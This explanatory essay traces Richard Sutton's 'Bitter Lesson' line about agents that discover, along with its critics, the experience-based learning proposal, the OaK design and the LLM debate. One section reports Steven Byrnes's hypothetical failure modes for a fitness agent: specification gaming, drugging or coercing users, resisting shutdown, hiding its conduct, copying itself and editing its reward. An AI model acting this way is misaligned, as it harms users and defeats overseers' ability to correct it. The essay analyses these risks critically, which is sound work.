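# Richard Sutton's line "AI agents that can discover like we can": meaning, later use and evidence

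## The sentence and the 2019 argument against building in human knowledge

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is a two-page essay on the history of artificial intelligence (AI) by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He concludes from 70 years of research that general methods which use growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods that rely on what researchers know about a particular problem. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers had hoped their own understanding of chess or speech would win. In the second-to-last sentence, he states what the field should aim for: "We want AI agents that can discover like we can ..." An agent is a program that acts and takes in the results. In the last sentence, Sutton adds that building in discoveries makes it harder to see how discovering works.

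Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Andrew Barto. More recently, he and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience.

The essay came more from long experience than from any event in 2019. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview of August 2026, Sutton recalled that he had written versions of it and given a talk on it at least a year before it was published. He traced it largely to the era of symbolic AI, when researchers wrote facts and rules into programs by hand. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that the field used to call search and learning "weak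 methods" because they used only general principles, and considered methods full of human knowledge strong.

Search here means trying out many possible moves or solutions by computation and keeping the best. A chess program searches when it plays through a huge number of continuations before it moves. Learning means changing a system's internal numbers, its weights, in response to data so that it performs better. In reinforcement learning, the data come from the system's own attempts. Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as learning "by trial-and-error, solely from rewards or punishments". In imitation, another way to learn, the system is trained to produce what a person produced in the same situation. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns by imitation to predict the next piece of text that people wrote, and its makers then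 usually train it further. Sutton's 2019 essay argued against building in, which means writing human knowledge of a domain into a program by hand instead of letting the program learn it. The essay does not mention LLMs.

Sutton uses "like we can" to mean that agents should have our ability to discover, by whatever means, not that they should think the way people do. Elsewhere in the essay he criticizes researchers for making systems work the way they believed their own minds worked. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that he treats animal learning as an inspiration but not a constraint.

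### The cases and the argument

Sutton draws the lesson from four fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Researchers who had worked from human understanding of the game complained that "brute force" was not a general strategy and not how people played. Some 20 years later, Go programs succeeded through large-scale search and self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate how good a position is. In speech recognition, some entrants in a 1970s competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA used knowledge of words, phonemes (the sound units of a language) and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical programs that did much more computation, and deep learning later used even more computation and less human knowledge. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, simple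 solid shapes or hand-designed image features, and neural networks that learn their own features have replaced them. Sutton observes that researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their agents, which always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run, he argues, this approach plateaus and even holds back progress, and the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposing approach of scaling up computation through search and learning.

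Sutton's line about discovery depends on a claim about minds as well as on this history. He holds that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Space, objects, other agents and symmetries, which researchers try to find simple ways to think about, all belong to an outside world whose complexity is endless. A programmer who builds in a neat theory of objects has therefore covered only a small part of what the program will need.

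Hand-built content helps at first, but Sutton gives several reasons why it later holds back progress. Researchers who spend time on knowledge have less time to spend on computation, and they become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in. The added knowledge also tends to complicate a program, which makes it harder for general methods to use more computation.

Search and learning improve as computation grows, and computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton bases this on a generalization of Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In his version, the cost of each unit of computation falls exponentially. He observes that most researchers have worked as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case adding knowledge would be one of the only ways to do better. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research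 project, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it outperform those that can't.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general procedures for finding knowledge, which he calls meta-methods, and not the knowledge itself. The world is too complex to capture exactly, so these methods must find good approximations to it, and they should do the searching instead of the researchers.

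Sutton supports the plateau and the power of computation with evidence from his four fields, but he asserts the endless complexity of minds without evidence. His argument makes a good case for preferring meta-methods whenever computation is growing fast, but it doesn't quite justify building in "only" meta-methods. Vision is the awkward case because, by his own account, the winning networks still use "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so the network can recognize a cat wherever it appears. This builds in a symmetry that humans know about space, and both space and symmetries are on Sutton's list of things that researchers should stop trying to simplify and build in.

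The essay's last sentence is about what researchers can understand, not how well their programs perform. Building in our discoveries, Sutton writes, "only makes it harder to see how the discovering process can be done". Suppose a programmer gives a chess program a library of grandmasters' openings. The program opens well, but the programmer has learned nothing about how a machine might discover those openings unaided. This would be true even if the program won every game, so the point doesn't depend on a plateau or Moore's law. The examples from the four fields don't support it either, because they only show which programs did better. Sutton made a related complaint about LLMs to Patel in 2025. He said people have fed them so much that nobody really knows what information they already had, which is one reason he thinks they are "not a good way to do science".

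### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), which gives six reasons for thinking Sutton wrong. The reasons that have lasted best all argue that people were still applying their ingenuity to these systems, but in different places. Engineers design the front end of an image network to handle objects anywhere in the frame, because making the network learn this for itself would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and training regime, and they collect and label the training images. Brooks thinks that encoding what a system should learn in the labels builds in knowledge just as much as writing the routine directly.

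Brooks's example is colour constancy, the ability to recognise a colour under changing light. A network for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks says no person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The relation between the colour of a pixel in the camera and the colour of the object is complicated, and the network had not learned it from tens of millions of training images. One could build a bigger training set, but that would shift the human labour to building the set.

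Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Sutton, whose argument leaves room for human ingenuity. He told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that "you need fancy algorithms," so long as they scale with computation, and someone who designs a better learning procedure is working on a meta-method. The criticism does apply to labels and to the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the frame, because both carry what people know about the world. Sutton made a similar complaint six years after this criticism, when he described LLMs to Patel as "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

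A commenter under Brooks's post suggested that built-in knowledge should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, but admitted that it is not at all obvious how to do this. That is a useful test, and convolution does fairly well on it, at least for ordinary photographs. A theory of how grandmasters think would probably fail, because a machine may have good moves available that no grandmaster would consider.

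Machines have also taken over some of the design work that Brooks had in mind. According to *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, a commentary on an interview with Sutton's former student David Silver, Google DeepMind built a system that used reinforcement learning to find its own reinforcement learning algorithms, and the result outperformed all those created by people. Brooks could reply that somebody still had to design that system, but this is human ingenuity applied to method, which is where Sutton wants it applied.

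The rest of Brooks's case is about the resources that AI systems need. A person may learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from billions. Only very large companies can pay for the biggest training runs. A self-driving car's computers need about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper, reporting that some computer architects saw the doubling time for a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. His lesson from the 70 years is that we should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

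The argument depends heavily on the doubling time. If computation doubles every twenty years, it grows only about 1.4 times in a decade, and a hand-built program might stay ahead for a whole career. In 2026 Sutton was still assuming a doubling every 18 months, which he described to Sequoia Capital as a hundredfold increase in ten years. Brooks's figure is for one chip, whereas Sutton's argument requires only that the same money buys more computation, which could come from cheaper chips as well as faster ones. The two men are closer on energy than they seem. Oak Lab's stated target is a system with a trillion parameters (weights) that runs on 20 watts, the same figure Brooks gave for the brain.

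### How much knowledge Sutton allows

Later critics have disputed that a method can work without any built-in content. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that machine learning is a formal method of induction and must draw on conceptual or theoretical resources before it can infer anything. If that is right, every meta-method includes some assumptions about the world, and building in "only meta-methods" can at most mean building in a few very general assumptions.

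*The Better Lesson?*, an essay on geometry and topology in deep learning, complains that the lesson has contributed to a general wariness of clever mathematical ideas in model design. It calls this wariness understandable but deplorable, since it often leads referees to reject promising research. The fault is in how people apply the lesson, which depends on how they read it. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "hard" reading, on which scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, on which approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. A referee would need something like the hard reading to justify rejecting mathematics on principle, whereas Sutton's remark about fancy algorithms fits the soft one.

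Sutton has been fairly consistent in saying that human knowledge and learning are compatible in principle but conflict in practice. In the opening paragraph of the 2019 essay, he writes that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they tend to. He told Patel in 2025 that one can always start from human knowledge and then do the scalable thing, but that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad". He thought the reason was that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach, though he called this speculation. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital, in milder terms, that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but "in practice they have been enemies", because people attached to existing knowledge wanted it to win and played learning down.

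Four fields that Sutton chose himself are weak support for the word "always." He doesn't count the cases in which built-in knowledge proved useful and was kept, and his own vision example includes one.

Patel asked Sutton what would happen once AI systems could do AI research, since the supply of researchers would then grow along with computation and hand-crafted solutions might become worthwhile. Sutton answered that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and does not necessarily apply to the next 70 years. A pattern in past research can make an approach to building the next system look more or less promising, but it cannot rule the approach out.

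Sutton's own project is stricter than his general advice. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, covered by the student newspaper The Tech in *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he described his quest for an agent's mind that "contains nothing specific to the world". In the same lecture he predicted that future textbooks would say, "Sure, we should build in some good domain knowledge," and then discuss the need for knowledge that grows in an open-ended way. Excluding built-in knowledge looks like a design goal for the agent he wants to make, and he does not require it of every useful system.

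### Where Sutton repeats the line and where he does not

In May 2026 Sutton also posted a 26-word version of the bitter lesson on X. As he retold it to Sequoia Capital, the advice is not to let human knowledge distract you, as it has distracted AI many times, and to concentrate on methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. This short version does not mention discovery. One of the hosts took the advice to mean scaling with computation rather than with data. Sutton replied, "Rather than scaling with human input." So he does not object to data as such, provided people do not have to supply it.

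The sentence is hard to find in Sutton's later work. He seems to have reused it in an August 2025 talk on OaK, his proposed design for an agent. The only evidence for this is a blogger's summary, which takes some of its quotations from the slides and gives the line in full, next to Sutton's case for building in only meta-methods. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract that the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) published for the recording of the talk, does not include the line.

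Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which argues for agents that learn mainly from their own experience, does not contain the line. It also does not cite the 2019 essay, although five of its 45 references are to work that Sutton wrote or co-wrote. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* nevertheless used the bitter lesson to introduce the paper. The link is fair, because Silver and Sutton restate the 2019 distinction when they write that the field, in turning to human data, lost "an agent's ability to self-discover its own knowledge".

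Sutton does not quote the line to Patel either, but he applies it from his first answer on. He says there that reinforcement learning is about understanding your world, whereas LLMs are about "mimicking people, doing what people say you should do". The "we" in the sentence has come to refer to different people. Rogers asks whose knowledge the bitter lesson concerns. In 2019 it was the researchers' own ideas about chess, the vocal tract or "how we think we think". An LLM's knowledge comes instead from the writing of a great many people who were not trying to build anything into a machine.

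## Learning from experience instead of from human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver and Sutton propose an alternative to agents that contain human discoveries. They argue that agents should learn mainly from experience, meaning the data an agent produces by acting in its environment and observing what happens.

They argue against relying on human data partly because they think AI developers have already used up most of the sources good enough to improve a strong agent, or soon will. They also write that progress from imitating people is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement of this. Another of their reasons would apply even if human data were unlimited. No text contains a theorem that nobody has thought of, so an agent cannot get it by imitation. This doesn't show that an agent trained on human text could never find the theorem, since people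 also reach new theorems from old ones. But the agent would need some way to tell good new ideas from bad ones, which imitation doesn't provide.

Silver and Sutton therefore want data that improves as the agent does. A strong enough agent soon has nothing left to learn from a fixed procedure for generating training examples. A chess program that plays against itself doesn't have this problem, because its opponent is always as good as it is.

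Silver and Sutton admit that learning from experience has already lost out once to learning from human data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go through self-play, found strategies that changed how people play both games. But such programs worked in simulators, on closed problems with one exactly defined reward, and never extended to open-ended problems in the real world. LLMs could handle a huge range of tasks, so most of the field switched to human data. In Silver and Sutton's account, agents lost the ability to "self-discover" knowledge as a result. Human raters replaced the machine's own estimates of how well it was doing. Starting from human text reduced its need to explore, and reasoning in human terms reduced its need for a model of the world. The two researchers hope to combine the breadth of LLMs with AlphaZero's ability to discover new knowledge.

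### The fitness assistant

The paper proposes four changes, and its most frequent example is a health assistant that helps a user get fitter. The assistant would have one long stream of experience, following the user's sleep, activity and diet for many months and adjusting its advice to the trends. It could also recommend something that doesn't help immediately, such as a week of rest, if that would make the user fitter by the summer. Silver and Sutton criticize current language systems for working mostly in short episodes, in which a user asks something, the system answers, and little or nothing carries over to the next conversation.

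The assistant would also observe and act outside conversation. It would read data directly from the user's wearable devices, rather than relying on what the user types as a chatbot does, and it could run code and operate other software. Silver and Sutton saw the beginnings of this in prototype agents that use a computer through the same interface as a person. They expect agents that explore this way to find strategies that might never occur to a human.

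The assistant would plan with a world model, which is a learned prediction of what each action would lead to. Suppose it is choosing whether to recommend a local gym or a health podcast. The model predicts how the user's heart rate and sleep would change in each case, and what the user would say later. The assistant compares the predictions and picks the better action. If the user's heart rate then differs from the prediction, the assistant corrects the model.

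Silver and Sutton want this kind of planning because they distrust methods of thought copied from people. They write that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments. An agent that never tests its inherited assumptions against the world would become an "echo chamber" of human knowledge. They accept that an agent could still use an LLM's reasoning to choose or evaluate steps in its plan.

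### Grounded rewards and the objection to them

The remaining change is to the reward, the number the assistant uses to compare predicted futures. LLM makers often get this number from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and think it keeps the agent from discovering strategies that its raters undervalue. A grounded reward measures the effects of an action, though it can still come from a person. A user who reports how tired they felt after a workout gives a grounded reward, while a trainer who approves the workout in advance does not.

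For the goal "improve my fitness", the paper suggests a reward that depends on heart rate, sleep and steps. A neural network would take in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment and turn them into one number. The authors give no formula, but a very simple version would be:

reward = a × (fall in resting heart rate, in beats per minute) + b × (hours of sleep) + c × (thousands of steps)

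Suppose the weights a, b and c all start at 1, and steps are counted in thousands. A day with a fall of 2 beats per minute in heart rate, 7 hours of sleep and 8,000 steps scores 17. If the user sleeps an hour less and walks 12,000 steps, the day scores 20, so the assistant learns to push for more walking. The user then complains of exhaustion. A second learning process, designed to satisfy the user, raises b, the weight on sleep, to 5. Now the first day scores 45 and the second 44, so the assistant starts to protect the user's sleep. Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimization, because the top level optimizes for user feedback while the lower level optimizes for the measured signals. They hope that a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of independent learning this way.

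Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that this won't make a powerful agent safe. Byrnes works on alignment for agents of roughly this type, meaning how to get them to pursue what people intend. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning, but he objects that the agent can raise its reward without doing what the user had in mind, which researchers call specification gaming. If the agent is rewarded for the steps a tracker registers, it could take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. It could also drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or force them to exercise endlessly and prevent them from switching the agent off.

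In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that user feedback could help. He discusses the thought experiment about an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and ends up covering the world in them. A system that responded to human distress, he says, would change course once the paperclips began to upset people. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that an agent could game user feedback too, by forcing people to give it good ratings. He also doesn't think the second learning process helps. He imagines it choosing weights for 100 different measurements, and argues that if every possible combination rewards something dangerous, no choice among them is safe.

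In the example above, the user complained and the reward changed before anything terrible happened. Byrnes accepts that this sort of correction works today. Developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, switch it off, change the reward and try again. He expects the method to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and try to avoid it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. Some corrections would also come too late, because a bad score would have little effect on an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere or edited its own reward. The world model makes the problem worse, since an assistant that can predict how the user will react to a gym recommendation can also predict when the user will try to switch it off.

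Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they argue that an agent which keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and adapt. They also argue that people can often correct a bad reward gradually, much as they change the goals they set one another when somebody games the system, though they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They expect the slowness of real experiments, such as drug trials, to limit how fast AI improves itself.

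This is a reasonable answer for mistakes that develop slowly and visibly, but it doesn't address an agent that conceals its mistakes, which is the case Byrnes cares about. His own conclusion is also stronger than his theoretical argument supports, and he reports no experiments on such agents. He thinks that, without some new technique, a powerful agent of this type that seemed kind would almost certainly be pretending. That depends on the agent having neither human social instincts nor the habits that LLMs pick up from human text. An agent that started with a lot of human data might be less alien than he supposes, though it would also be further from what Sutton wants.

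The objection matters for Sutton's line about discovery because an agent free to find strategies that no human rater would have suggested can also find bad ones, like the paint shaker, and grounded rewards can't easily limit it to the good ones. Byrnes points out that other researchers at Google DeepMind, where Silver then worked, consider long-term strategies that people don't understand a danger to avoid. Developers could reward the assistant only for the user's fitness over the next hour, but it would then lose the long-term planning that made it attractive. Byrnes regretfully thinks that long-term goals are probably necessary for general AI. He knows of no reward that would make such an agent safe, and says he has no good plan of his own.

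### The big world hypothesis

Sutton thinks an agent that learns from grounded rewards must keep learning after training, while people use it. His reason is the big world hypothesis, which he and Khurram Javed published in 2024. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their definition, that an agent is often "orders of magnitude smaller" than the world in which it must make decisions. If so, nobody can give the agent everything it will need beforehand, either by hand or by training.

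Javed and Sutton argue that bigger computers will not solve this, because the world grows more complex along with them. Their best argument is that the world contains other agents. Javed told Sequoia Capital that if you built the two largest AI systems in the world, neither could fully model the other, because they would be equally complex. Sutton used his hosts as an example. He was talking to them about investing, so what they were thinking mattered to him, and he could not have learned it from any artificial dataset.

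An agent this small relative to its world has to rely on rough approximations. An approximation that works well in one part of the world will work poorly in another, so Sutton wants the agent to keep adjusting to the part it is in. The fitness assistant may have learned from millions of people that evening runs are healthy, but it would still need to find out that this user can't sleep after them.

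One of the Sequoia hosts objected that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and to fix it each time it didn't match real roads. He accepts learning from simulators if the agents build them, because an agent can correct its own world model when a prediction fails. This is a good argument for ending the reliance on engineers to build and fix simulators, but it also implies that a company with enough engineers can solve a valuable problem while still relying on them.

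*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that different AI models come to represent the same underlying reality as they improve. If that is right, an agent trained in a rich enough range of simulated worlds might work in the real one without further learning. The argument from other minds makes it hard to believe that any agent could capture everything, but it doesn't show how much an agent loses when it stops learning. For a stable task, the loss may be small.

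Sutton and his collaborators also differ on what counts as learning at run time. In a footnote to their paper, Sutton and Silver allow adaptation "by any means", including by a system that keeps its weights fixed and responds to feedback held in its context, the text it is currently working with. But when a Sequoia Capital host mentioned in 2026 that chatbots remember things about their users, Sutton replied that "their weights never change". Javed said that context is useful but that weights must change too. He compared this to people who can no longer walk because they have lost the sense of where their limbs are, and who relearn over two or three years by watching their feet.

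One of the hosts raised the coding company Cursor as a commercial exception, because it updates the weights of its autocomplete model with data from many users. Javed agreed that this is real continual learning but considers it inefficient, because someone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everybody else's data.

### OaK and Oak Lab

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that learns everything from experience. It follows this principle more strictly than his proposal with Silver. In that paper, he and Silver count the theorem-proving program AlphaProof as an early sign of the new era, although it started from about a hundred thousand human proofs. An OaK agent would start with no knowledge of any particular world. Its only goal would be to maximize a single reward number, since Sutton holds that every goal can take this form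 (The Decoder, *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"*).

An abstract of Sutton's 2026 lecture from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, lists five steps by which the agent builds up its own concepts. At the lecture, according to The Tech, Sutton showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and imagined it wondering whether it could make a toy's sound happen again. The five steps might go like this for the baby:

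1. The agent creates a feature, a signal that picks out something about its situation. Here the feature is the sound of the toy.
2. It poses a subproblem, which is to bring that feature about again.
3. It learns to solve the subproblem. The solution is an "option", a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as shaking the toy until it sounds.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the agent will end up if it follows the option and how much reward it will collect on the way.
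5. It plans with the model. It can now consider fetching the toy and then shaking it, without working out each movement of the arm.

The steps then repeat, and the agent builds more abstract features from those that proved useful in planning, limited only by computing power. OaK comes closest to the 2019 line in the second step, because the agent sets its own problems. Sutton said of the baby that "in no way are all possible sub-problems built in."

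*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) demonstrates the steps after feature creation on a small scale, partly in a simple grid of four rooms. In its subproblems, the agent gets a bonus for reaching a feature but still collects its ordinary rewards and penalties on the way, so it doesn't learn to ignore them to reach the feature. The demonstration ran the steps one after another, whereas in OaK they would all run at once, and the results of planning would influence which features the agent keeps.

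Sutton regards two parts as unsolved: making new features out of existing ones, and reliable continual learning, which all the steps need. When an ordinary neural network learns from one new example at a time, the changes can overwrite what it knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. At MIT in May 2026, Sutton said the lack of continual learning was the main reason he couldn't show OaK working on a large scale.

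Three months later he told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable". One part of his cure is to have the system learn a separate step size for each weight, which controls how far that weight moves in response to an error. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the weights it concerns. The other part is an algorithm called continual backprop. Standard training starts with random weights and gradually loses their variety, so continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and further training shows which are useful. This might help with learning new features as well as with forgetting. Javed doesn't think these methods can simply be applied to an existing LLM, because the system has to learn how to learn from the start. The cure is still a research plan, and Sutton hoped to put the pieces together "in the next couple years".

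Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that no system yet learns a model and then plans with it, though he half expected a counterexample. His paper with Silver cites one, a program that mastered Atari games, Go, chess and shogi "by planning with a learned model". Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

If OaK worked, Byrnes's objection would also apply to it, because its behaviour would still depend on what the single reward number measures. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that open-ended learning without supervision creates further severe alignment problems. An agent that keeps inventing concepts and subproblems may become quite different from the one its developers tested.

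Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build the design. Both had been at Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported that, in announcing the move, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas". The lab's algorithms learn from each moment of experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying it. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's first research post, which is about noise. The standard training method attributes each error to all the weights, so it learns random variation along with real patterns. The lab's alternative, NetworkIDBD, assigns credit only to signals that predict something. In the lab's tests, it learned the pattern where the standard method failed.

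Kahn (2026) reported in January, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, that Silver had left to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Javed told Sequoia Capital that Oak Lab would stay small at first, and that results from the new methods would almost certainly be worse than the state of the art before they got better. He thinks this is why the big labs, which have products to maintain, can't take this approach.

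## Whether language models contain discoveries or can make them

Many people cite the bitter lesson as a reason to build bigger LLMs. Gary Marcus, in *Game over for pure LLMs*, writes that advocates of scaling "love the essay, and refer to it often". One of Sequoia Capital's hosts told Sutton that "bitter lesson pilled" may be the phrase she hears most in meetings. Yet Sutton told her that LLMs are "both a positive example and a negative example" of the lesson. They are a positive example because training on the internet let developers use far more computation. He thinks they may become a negative one because the internet is finite and the world is much bigger than what people have stored there.

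The negative half of Sutton's line is a prediction when applied to LLMs. In his 2019 examples, the programs full of human knowledge had already lost, whereas LLMs will lose only if something better comes along. Sutton seems to accept this. According to The Tech, he said at MIT in May 2026 that "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach eventually supersedes them.

### Knowledge written by hand and knowledge learned from text

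A speech program of the 1970s might contain a table of English phonemes because a researcher had typed it in. An LLM can produce a similar table, although nobody typed one in, because it learned from text that describes phonemes. Both systems contain something people discovered, but in his 2019 essay Sutton clearly criticizes only the typed table. He praises later speech systems that learned from "huge training sets". People had to make and transcribe many of the recordings in those sets, so Sutton evidently did not think that learning from human data was the same as building in human knowledge.

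Rogers calls it a loophole that a developer can write no rules and still depend on a vast amount of human knowledge supplied as training data.

Most of Sutton's 2019 objections don't apply to LLMs. Training on text doesn't require researchers to spend years on theories of grammar, and it doesn't complicate the method, since predicting the next word is a simple task that can use as much computation as developers have. The objection that still applies is that it becomes harder to see how discovery works. In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech from 2026, Sutton says that in practice we can't know how close an LLM's story or poem is to its sources, because the internet is too big.

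The words "contain what we have discovered" fit an LLM well, but the 2019 argument behind them mostly doesn't apply to LLMs. Sutton still uses the line against hand-coding. He came close to repeating it in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where he said that we shouldn't try to build in the regularities people have found and should let the agent discover them for itself. The Chinese journalist 胡 (2026), who reported the remark in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, presents it as a criticism of researchers who want to hard-code human knowledge. To extend the line to LLMs, Sutton needs further arguments, which he set out in his 2025 interview with Patel.

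### Sutton's argument to Patel

In the episode's title, Patel says that Sutton "thinks LLMs are a dead end", and the phrase also appears in Patel's introduction and a chapter heading. Sutton doesn't use it when he argues against LLMs. He says that trying to do without a goal is "exactly starting in the wrong place". *Experience beats knowledge*, from the National University of Singapore's NUS News, reports his equally harsh prediction that people will one day see LLMs as a "momentary fixation of the world". But he is less dismissive in Sequoia Capital's summary of the 2026 interview, which has him saying that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

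Sutton began by arguing that LLMs mimic people. He said they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, so he denied that they have a world model. Patel objected that an LLM can predict how a user is likely to respond if you ask it. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the user did something else, meaning that it wouldn't adjust itself after the mistake.

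Sutton then argued that an LLM has no goal. He likes the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that an LLM's goal is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Sutton replied that this doesn't count, because a goal has to be about affecting the world, and predicting a token doesn't influence what it will be.

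Patel described the usual plan for building on an LLM, which is to train it on human text and then let it learn from experience. The text supplies a prior, a reasonable first guess about how to approach a problem. Sutton rejected this because a prior must be about something that can turn out to be right or wrong. A chess beginner's belief that it is good to control the centre qualifies, since wins and losses will test it. He argued that an LLM's conversation has no goal, so there is no right thing to say and nothing for a prior to be about. He added that, historically, researchers who start with human knowledge tend to get locked into it.

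The step about priors looks weakest. It holds for a system that only ever imitates, but developers can give an LLM a goal after its first training, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. Sutton himself told Patel that reinforcement learning can use knowledge provided by people, because the reward makes it possible to check that knowledge. By the same reasoning, the habits an LLM learned from human programmers become a prior once they are tested against a reward.

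### Human data as a starting point

Patel replied at more length in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He argues that imitation is reinforcement learning over a very short horizon. Each attempt lasts for one token, and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. The score is usually the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", giving "Paris" a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1, while giving it 0.1 scores about −2.3. Training changes the weights to raise the score.

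The arithmetic is right, but the comparison leaves out the consequences of the learner's choices, which matter to Sutton. The training text continues the same way whatever the model predicts, so the model gets no evidence about what its choices lead to. It is also given the correct token every time, whereas a reinforcement learner finds out only how well its own choice did.

Patel's better argument is that imitation helps a system learn from real results later. He compares Sutton's objection to telling someone who is pasteurizing milk to stop boiling it because they eventually want to serve it cold. Developers used reinforcement learning to further train LLMs that had learned from human text, and the resulting systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote whole working applications. Nobody knew how to do this from scratch. A network with random weights would produce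 gibberish instead of a proof, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from.

Patel also takes up the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel. The fuel will run out, but people could not have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without it. Patel makes the same point about Go. AlphaGo started from human games and AlphaZero from nothing, and both played better than any person. AlphaZero was stronger, but it also used much more computation. Patel concludes that human data did no harm but stopped helping much at a large enough scale. This is evidence against the claim that human knowledge always holds a field back, though it supports Sutton on how to build the best system in the end. Patel more or less accepts that division, and expects LLMs to reach human-level general AI first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision.

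In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), the roboticist Kyle Vedder gives a history of LLMs that partly supports each side. Imitation taught early chatbots to guess confidently, because a confident guess usually looks more like the right answer than an admission of doubt does. It also gave them no reason to learn what causes what, and they treated their own earlier mistakes as evidence. These faults are roughly what Sutton's account would lead you to expect. But Vedder says that reinforcement learning has since removed most of them and now uses most training computation. Sutton's argument against pure imitation therefore applies to only part of how developers train current LLMs.

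In his summary of Sutton's position, Patel anticipates the reply that even the tasks used for reinforcement learning are "human furnished playgrounds", which people build to teach skills they have chosen. That's a fair description of many of them, but it is an objection to people choosing what the system practises, and it doesn't show that starting from human text was a mistake.

Vedder expects robotics to follow the same path, which he calls the bitter lesson arriving in robot learning. Developers would first train a robot's network on large amounts of human behaviour, then improve it by reinforcement learning in simulation. His evidence for the imitation stage is GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that learned partly from first-person video and recordings of people operating robots remotely, and that could control robots on basic tasks without special training. But robotics has no equivalent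 of the internet to draw on, and Vedder thinks it would be impractical for people to correct a robot on every new task. He agrees with Sutton that imitation won't be enough. They disagree about whether imitation is the right place to start and about simulators, since Vedder favours the traditional kind that engineers build.

### The cost of starting again

In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Andrew Trask argues that Sutton overlooks how much computation human knowledge saves. He says relearning everything from first principles would require something like a rerun of evolution, which might take more than 10^50 operations. He puts current models at around 10^26, roughly 10^24 times fewer.

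Trask doesn't show how he gets the larger figure, 10^50 operations, but he mentions 4.5 billion years of evolution and about 10^30 organisms. If that many organisms were alive throughout, they would have lived for a combined total of about 1.4 × 10^47 seconds, which would allow each organism about 700 operations a second. But Trask says the figure accounts for neural activity, and nearly all of these organisms would be microbes, which have no nerve cells. The figure could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

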